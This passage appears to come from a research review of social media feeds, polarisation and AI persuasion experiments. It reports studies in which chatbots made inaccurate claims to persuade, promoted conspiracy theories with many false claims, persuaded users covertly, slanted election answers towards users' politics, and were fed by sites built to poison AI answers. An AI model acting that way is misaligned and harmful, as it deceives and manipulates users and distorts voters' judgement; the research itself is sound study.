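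The political scientist Alexander Coppock defends nearly the opposite view in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). Across many survey experiments, he finds that people on both sides of an issue move a little in the direction of the information they receive, and by similar amounts. He and Andrew Guess had earlier revisited a famous 1979 Stanford experiment, which gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence. Both camps reported that the evidence had made them more extreme. But the experiment relied on participants' own judgements of how far their views had moved, and had no group that received different evidence. When Guess and Coppock assigned the evidence at random and measured attitudes directly, they found no such backlash.

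The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues had a language model argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The participants' belief fell, which Rand takes as a sign that even committed believers respond to evidence that addresses their own reasons. The result counts against a strong form of Kahan's theory. It is weaker evidence about distrust, since people who regarded the model as neutral had no reason to discount its arguments.

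Coppock's results limit how far the two-group example applies. A group moves away from a report only if it thinks the source is wrong more often than right. Backlash is rare in experiments, so most partisans must think the sources of most factual messages are right more often than wrong. Groups can still differ more mildly in how much they trust a source. If one group puts r at 80% and the other at 60%, both move towards the claim, but a 20-point gap opens between them.

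Polarisation can also occur despite parallel movement, because two groups that respond identically to facts will drift apart if each hears only the facts that favour its own side. The researcher chooses what participants read in a survey experiment, whereas a recommendation algorithm selects much of what people read on their phones.

### Whether feeds explain the long trend

Feeds are the persuasion tool with the longest record of mass use, and the history only partly supports the common claim that they cause political hatred. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) uses election surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades, with answers about parties converted to a common 0 to 100 scale. In the United States, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other grew from 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020, the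 largest rise of the twelve. The gap grew less in five other countries and shrank in the remaining six, which included Germany, Sweden and Britain.

Social media spread through all twelve countries, so feeds alone cannot explain the American rise, which also began decades before Facebook existed. Feeds may still have made things worse in a country that already had two hostile parties and partisan television. Researchers cannot tell from national trends, because too much else changed in the same years, so they turned to experiments.

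### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

During the 2020 presidential campaign, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on experiments that altered what consenting users saw. The academics had the final say over their analyses, took no money from Meta, and could publish whatever they found. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to monitor the collaboration, still judged that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

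*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how one-sided people's feeds were. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

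Nyhan and colleagues then reduced exposure to like-minded sources for three months, from 24 September to 23 December, in an experiment with 23,377 users. Posts from these sources fell to 36.2% of the feed in the treatment group and stayed at 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because most of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. Surveys after the election showed no measurable change in any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Participants in the treatment group slightly offset the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they did see.

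In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, so the algorithm had been promoting the former and suppressing the latter. Neither ideological nor affective polarisation changed significantly. In another experiment the researchers hid all reshared posts, and polarisation again stayed the same.

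In the most drastic treatment, the researchers paid some users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while a control group deactivated theirs for only the first week. Among the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the study, the effects on affective and ideological polarisation were close to zero. An earlier experiment, from 2018, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation, so the result may depend on when the experiment is run.

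Critics have raised two serious objections. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, argued that the experiments came too late. By the autumn of 2020, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, thousands of users had already joined very large groups that would fill their feeds however posts were ordered. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, so the control group was partly seeing an unusually cautious version of the feed. Both objections limit what the null results can rule out, though neither shows that the normal algorithm polarised anyone.

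### Re-ranking posts by what they say

The Facebook researchers had selected posts by who wrote them or when. In the summer of 2024 another team selected them by content, using a language model to analyse every political post as it arrived. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes the experiment. The team did not need the cooperation of X, formerly Twitter, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later.

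The model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the researchers intervened. After three days of normal use, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, and inserted extra ones into others' feeds near posts they would have seen anyway. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

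People felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 0 to 100 scale when their feeds had 91% fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder when they had 23% more. Both results only just pass the usual significance test, and plausible values for the first run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two treatments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been trying to please the researchers.

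Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of the American trend, which makes them sound more lasting than anyone has shown. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, and the accompanying changes in anger and sadness appeared only in answers to questions inside the feed. The participants were American partisans who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there, and the study took place during an election campaign.

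Older algorithms ranked posts by clicks and follows, while a language model can rank them by the attitudes they express, so whoever controls such a feed can increase hostility as easily as reduce it. Platforms may have no strong commercial reason to do either, since neither treatment significantly changed how often people visited, shared or liked. Political posts attracted more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

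### X's own algorithm

A separate experiment tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could observe the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

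Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People who did so were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarisation and party identity did not change, and switching the algorithm off had no effect on any of these measures.

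Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. Users new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so switching back to that feed would not have restored what they used to see. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably made such choices long before the experiment, and switching the algorithm off could not undo those choices. The study provides evidence for something close to Haugen's complaint about the groups on Facebook.

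The explanation is plausible but not proven. The result for switching the algorithmic feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. The study covers one platform in one summer, and the direction of the effect may depend on who owns the platform.

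### Why null results and real effects can both hold

The experiments changed very different amounts of political material. Nyhan and colleagues' participants saw about one fewer uncivil post per day, out of some 260 posts. Their experiment moved posts from like-minded friends down the feed, which mostly removes non-political posts such as holiday photographs. Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile, and the re-ranking removed nine in ten of those. The two teams defined the unwanted posts differently, but the second reduction was clearly much larger.

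The effects are also closer together than "no effect" and "three years of polarisation" suggest. If Americans' ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 degrees, a two-degree shift is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The Facebook experiment could confidently rule out only effects slightly larger than that. Its estimates were much nearer zero, though, so the results do differ.

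Different attitudes probably respond to different content and at different speeds. Removing hostile posts changed how warmly people felt about their opponents. An algorithm that favoured conservative posts changed opinions about current events but not partisan feeling. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts. Nobody has tested this with an experiment lasting years.

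Even a ten-year experiment would miss part of the effect, because it compares people who live in the same society. If feeds reward angry candidates, more of them will stand for office, and both the treatment and control groups will see them on television, so comparing the groups won't reveal the change. The cross-country figures include such changes. They suggest that feeds do not produce growing hatred everywhere, though they don't rule it out in the United States.

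Researchers in this area have paid the least attention to disagreement about whom to trust, the defining feature of a tribal information environment. Hiding reshared posts produced no detectable change in people's reported trust in the media. On X, exposure to the algorithm led people to follow more activists but did not change how many news organisations they followed. Activists are openly on one side, so a reader who gets more news from them has more occasion to judge it by whose side it comes from.

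## Persuasive power in controlled experiments

Most of the direct evidence on Kokotajlo's first premise, that AI makes persuasion stronger, comes from experiments with chatbots. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among messages that somebody has already written, a chatbot writes its own and can answer an objection as soon as a reader raises it.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant, usually someone who takes online surveys for pay, reads a political statement and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then assigns the participant at random to a treatment group, whose members talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, or to a control group, whose members do not. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

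persuasive effect = average final rating (treatment) − average final rating (control).

Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points. The control group rose 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because of something in the news or because people answer a question differently the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

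An average shift of 9 points can mean that everyone moved by 9, or that one person in five moved by 45 and nobody else moved. The figure also depends on what the control group did. If that group read arguments written by a human, a result of zero means only that the chatbot was as persuasive as the human, and both may have changed many minds.

Some researchers contact their participants again weeks or months later, which addresses Barnes's doubt about opinions reported straight after a chat.

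### Model size, training, instructions and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation accounted for part of this, since a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers by about seven points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by a little over ten.

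The researchers varied several features of the chatbots separately, to find out which of them mattered.

| What the researchers changed | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's first training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
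| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them all in the same way. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, whose developers each use their own undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between versions.

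Hackenburg and his colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive, much as Barnes had imagined in 2021. They took 56,283 earlier conversations, with measurements of how far each participant's views had shifted, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that shift. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so the result also bears on which actors can afford a strong persuasion tool.

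Personalisation, which means adapting a message to what is known about the individual, added less than one point whichever method the researchers used. They gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. The result is evidence against Kokotajlo's expectation that tools would gain much of their power by learning what works on a particular sort of person, but it does not rule that out. A chatbot without a profile still adapts to whatever the participant types, so the experiment compared some personalisation with slightly more. The models also lacked the information an assistant might gather about its user over a year.

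The researchers estimated that the best combination of all these features would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

### Voters and candidates

Many people have thought little about a given policy, so their opinions on it are easier to change than their choice between presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with a model could change voters' preferences during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The model argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five rounds. In all three countries, people's preferences shifted towards that candidate by more than Lin and colleagues say is typical of video advertisements. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts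 ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, also found an effect.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but their opinions still moved. Arguments about policy that used facts and evidence worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, however, the models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge and point out that it happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful. Two campaigns that used the same model with the same honest intentions could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

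### Canvassers and champion debaters

A chatbot can persuade people without being better at it than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey takers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers offered most groups of human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

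| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey takers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically some 10,000 conversations over their careers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Their own choice of issues, and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
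| The same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue from information | about 13 |

The debaters could use the coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Forty-three of the 56 returned for the coaching. They made about 50% more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, based on the AI's results in the same study, which differ slightly from the pooled figure in the table. No individual human reliably beat the AI. Among people initially opposed to the stance being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to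 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made its replies slower and shorter. The AI normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the AI had to wait 92 seconds and use only about 55 words, the difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of 1.7 points either way.

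The AI's advantage in this study therefore came mostly from writing speed, and the study's rules enlarged it. Nobody could paste in text, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaigner with prepared paragraphs might do better. A spoken conversation could also remove much of the human handicap, because the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster. An AI with a voice would also have to keep to a pace its listener could follow. The comparison did not include people the listener already trusts, such as friends and doctors.

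The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Because the amounts were small and the researchers had just handed out the money, the result is poor evidence about what people would do with their own savings or their vote.

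### Why the number of claims seems to matter

The most persuasive chatbots state a lot of facts, or what look like facts. Researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Of the eight strategies they gave the models, providing facts and evidence worked best. Telling personal stories and appealing to the listener's moral values, both of which persuasion researchers had recommended, worked less well, and the moral appeals did worse than no strategy at all.

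The 2026 study also supports this account. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments much lower and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of its empathy and of how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

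These results do not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because a slower, briefer chatbot differs from a fast one in other ways. If the claims do persuade, each may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a given person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. This last possibility would be much the worst for collective judgement, and the experiments do not distinguish it from the others.

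When AI models make more claims to persuade people, the extra claims are often less accurate. Hackenburg's team had a language model check 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered accuracy by about two percentage points among the open models. In the conditions that persuaded most, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

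False claims seem to be a by-product of this style of argument, not what makes it persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of well-established ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is also not inevitable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them about five percentage points more accurate without measurably changing how persuasive they were.

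Readers' own judgement provides little protection against false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Why some studies find less

Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans were equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. (The comparison is with human persuaders, so the result does not mean that the models had no effect.)

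The age and design of the studies explain much of the conflict with later work. Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search in May 2025. Five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven come from single messages, which don't let a model answer objections or add further claims. The 12 results also differ by far more than chance would allow, so their average describes none of them well. Model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of the variation, but with only 12 data points almost any three factors would fit closely.

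Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven newer models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. Their earlier study, which used an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The new experiments measured the increase in the share of people who supported a policy, so the figures are not comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their residents, a conversation with an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5.

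On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment is surprisingly large for samples that differed only slightly, but the AI's effect is larger than either figure.

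The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which must have taken several minutes to read and answer. Per minute of attention, the advertisement on immigration may well have been more persuasive than the chatbot. A campaign also has to win that attention, whereas researchers pay survey participants for it.

In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues reused the exact instruction that had worked best in 2025, which told models to argue from information. Across all models it made no clear difference, which complicates the account based on information density. It seemed to help Gemini a little, while GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Claude was the most persuasive family of models and Grok generally the least. Telling models to pack in facts evidently doesn't make all of them more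 persuasive, and some may argue that way without being told.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training from the 2025 study. They trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to persuade, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training on the examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. Training on the pairs had no measurable further effect, and texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral ones.

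The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The model that gained from examples in 2026 had just been trained on conspiracy sites, so it had more room to improve at arguing than the ordinary chat models of 2025. The pairs came from the same collection as the examples and so added little new information, whereas the successful method in 2025 used tens of thousands of new conversations and chose among a dozen replies at every turn. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis plan, and one of their supplementary analyses gives GPT-4 a clear advantage over neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages of the two groups. Their study is best read as a sign that cheap training can make a small model more persuasive, which the larger study also found.

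Results on personalisation conflict as well. In the debates that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. The paper is often cited for the claim that personalisation makes a large difference, but this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for customised messages is consistent with the small gain in the experiments with 76,977 people. The result for interactive messages conflicts with those experiments, which deserve more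 weight on this point because they were much larger.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in participants' views fades within weeks. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

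In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to canvassers, debaters or AI models five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered again about the political issues, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

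About 14% of the AI's effect remained after five months. If people had kept losing about 60% of the remaining change every month, only 1% would have been left, which suggests that most of the change fades fast and a small part stays. The estimate is loose because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the two follow-ups involved different models and questions. But an effect that lasts this long is unlikely to come only from participants who wanted to please the researchers.

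A lasting shift of two points from one 14-minute chat is small for one person but could matter if millions of people had such chats. Researchers do not yet know whether the shifts from repeated conversations add up, and the first long field experiment, which ran for eight weeks, found little effect.

### Whether stronger arguments favour the truth

The best-known evidence for the hope that highly persuasive AI will favour the truth is an experiment by David Rand and his colleagues, published in 2024, in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The fall in belief lasted, and later variations of the experiment traced it to the relevant facts and evidence that the chatbot supplied. If facts change minds, and true beliefs have more facts on their side, better persuaders should help the truth, but in those experiments the chatbot argued only against the theories.

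*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A separate check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found that people who chat about something else hardly change their minds. The figures are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

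| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

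On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. Participants also thought the model that promoted the theory argued better and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked this model because it confirmed something they already half believed, which is also why sycophantic assistants appeal to people.

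A single instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds but left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations where the model was told to argue for a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. In the rest it argued as instructed, but with about two thirds of the usual effect. If the effects add up, it would take about 2.4 conversations promoting falsehoods under this instruction to cancel one rebutting them. The instruction protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to include it. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same without the instruction. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

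The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements that the model had selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation and Anna in Breakey's example use the same method. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models raised belief in the theories by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

Truth did have some advantages that do not show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a conversation against it. It rose by at most nine points after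 a conversation in favour, and the rise was not clearly more than chance for any model. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe, which would slow the spread of falsehoods from those a chatbot has convinced. Nobody published anything, so this is still a guess about real behaviour.

Corrections worked too. When the researchers revealed the deception and had a second model rebut the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started. But these participants were told within minutes that they had been misled and exactly how, while someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out.

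All of these theories were old enough for someone to have gathered evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief when there was still little evidence. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking to a chatbot about the theory lowered belief in it by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about six compared with a list of the known facts. The effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot about Trump were less inclined to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after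 the second experiment, those who had talked about Kirk were as suspicious as other participants about an attack on a church, though slightly less inclined to believe in conspiracies in general.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories. It asked people what evidence would change their minds and urged them to wait for reliable sources. This persuaded people even though the chatbot had few facts to offer. Waiting for reliable sources is good advice about a rumour, but it would sound just as reasonable in reply to an early and accurate warning, which also has little evidence behind it at first. Costello and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot could talk people out of believing such a warning.

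## Reach: from experiments to elections and influence campaigns

Reach is the number of people who receive a persuasive message and attend to it. Persuaders outside an experiment, such as campaigns and foreign governments, have to find their own audience and keep its attention despite everything else on people's phones. Kokotajlo's second premise, that the added strength of AI persuasion carries over into daily life, depends mostly on reach.

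As a rough guide,

impact ≈ reach × effect per person × persistence,

where persistence is the share of the effect that remains when it counts, for instance on election day. Suppose a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, 40% of the change lasts until the election, and 1% of voters talk to it. The average voter then moves by 10 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points. An advertisement that moves its viewers by 1 point, a tenth of which lasts, does more if 60% of voters watch it, because 1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tenfold advantage in persuasiveness can come to nothing. The formula also leaves things out. People who have changed their minds may go on to persuade their friends, and opponents may answer back.

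The political scientist John Zaller drew the same distinction in 1992, when he divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies his distinction to chatbots. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaign methods. A campaign would welcome a saving of a quarter to a half, but it is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

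### An eight-week field experiment

One of the framework's co-authors later tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it without disclosing this. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

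Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

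Both figures come from the same experiment and concern the same policy, so differences between samples or topics cannot explain the gap. The actual cause is less clear. The covert figure is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. An average of 0.034 is roughly what would result if the covert chatbot was as persuasive as the open one but reached only one user in ten, because the other nine never raised the subject. The same average would result if secrecy made the chatbot's argument much weaker for every user, which is likely to some extent because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose cannot press a point for ten minutes.

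The estimate is also imprecise, although it is reported to three decimal places. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would make the estimate uncertain by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations either way. The true effect of the covert chatbot could be zero or about 0.1, which is still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla's experiment tested one chatbot on one economic policy, so its results cannot be generalised to all of politics. People who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom bring up economic policy, but they might bring up vaccines or immigration more often. The experiment's eight weeks were also shorter than the "some months" that Barnes allowed for an emotional bond to form. The chatbot always argued against the user's existing beliefs, whereas a faction that wants to keep its members would have its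 chatbot agree with them, which the experiment did not test.

### What people ask ordinary chatbots about elections

The experiment imitates a channel that already exists. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of CITP, a research centre at Princeton, reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters word the question. It also reports that 65% say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search engines. These users already give the chatbot their attention, which campaigns find hardest to get.

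The Princeton researchers wanted to know what answers such people get. In the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, they had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, which may reveal the user's politics. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory had been on.

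With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The results are preliminary, and the slant is tiny, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale in the main comparison. It could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. But it reaches a large audience, and it runs in the opposite direction to the arguments in Kalla's experiment.

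People who want to influence voters can also try to influence the chatbots voters consult. In October 2026 a cybersecurity firm found dozens of suspicious "local news" sites that appeared designed to feed AI answers about candidates, according to a news digest from Bowdoin College (2026). Such a site can reach voters without having any direct readers, as long as a search tool quotes it. It is not known how many answers the sites changed.

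### AI advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements than on chatbots. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising, published running totals throughout the year.

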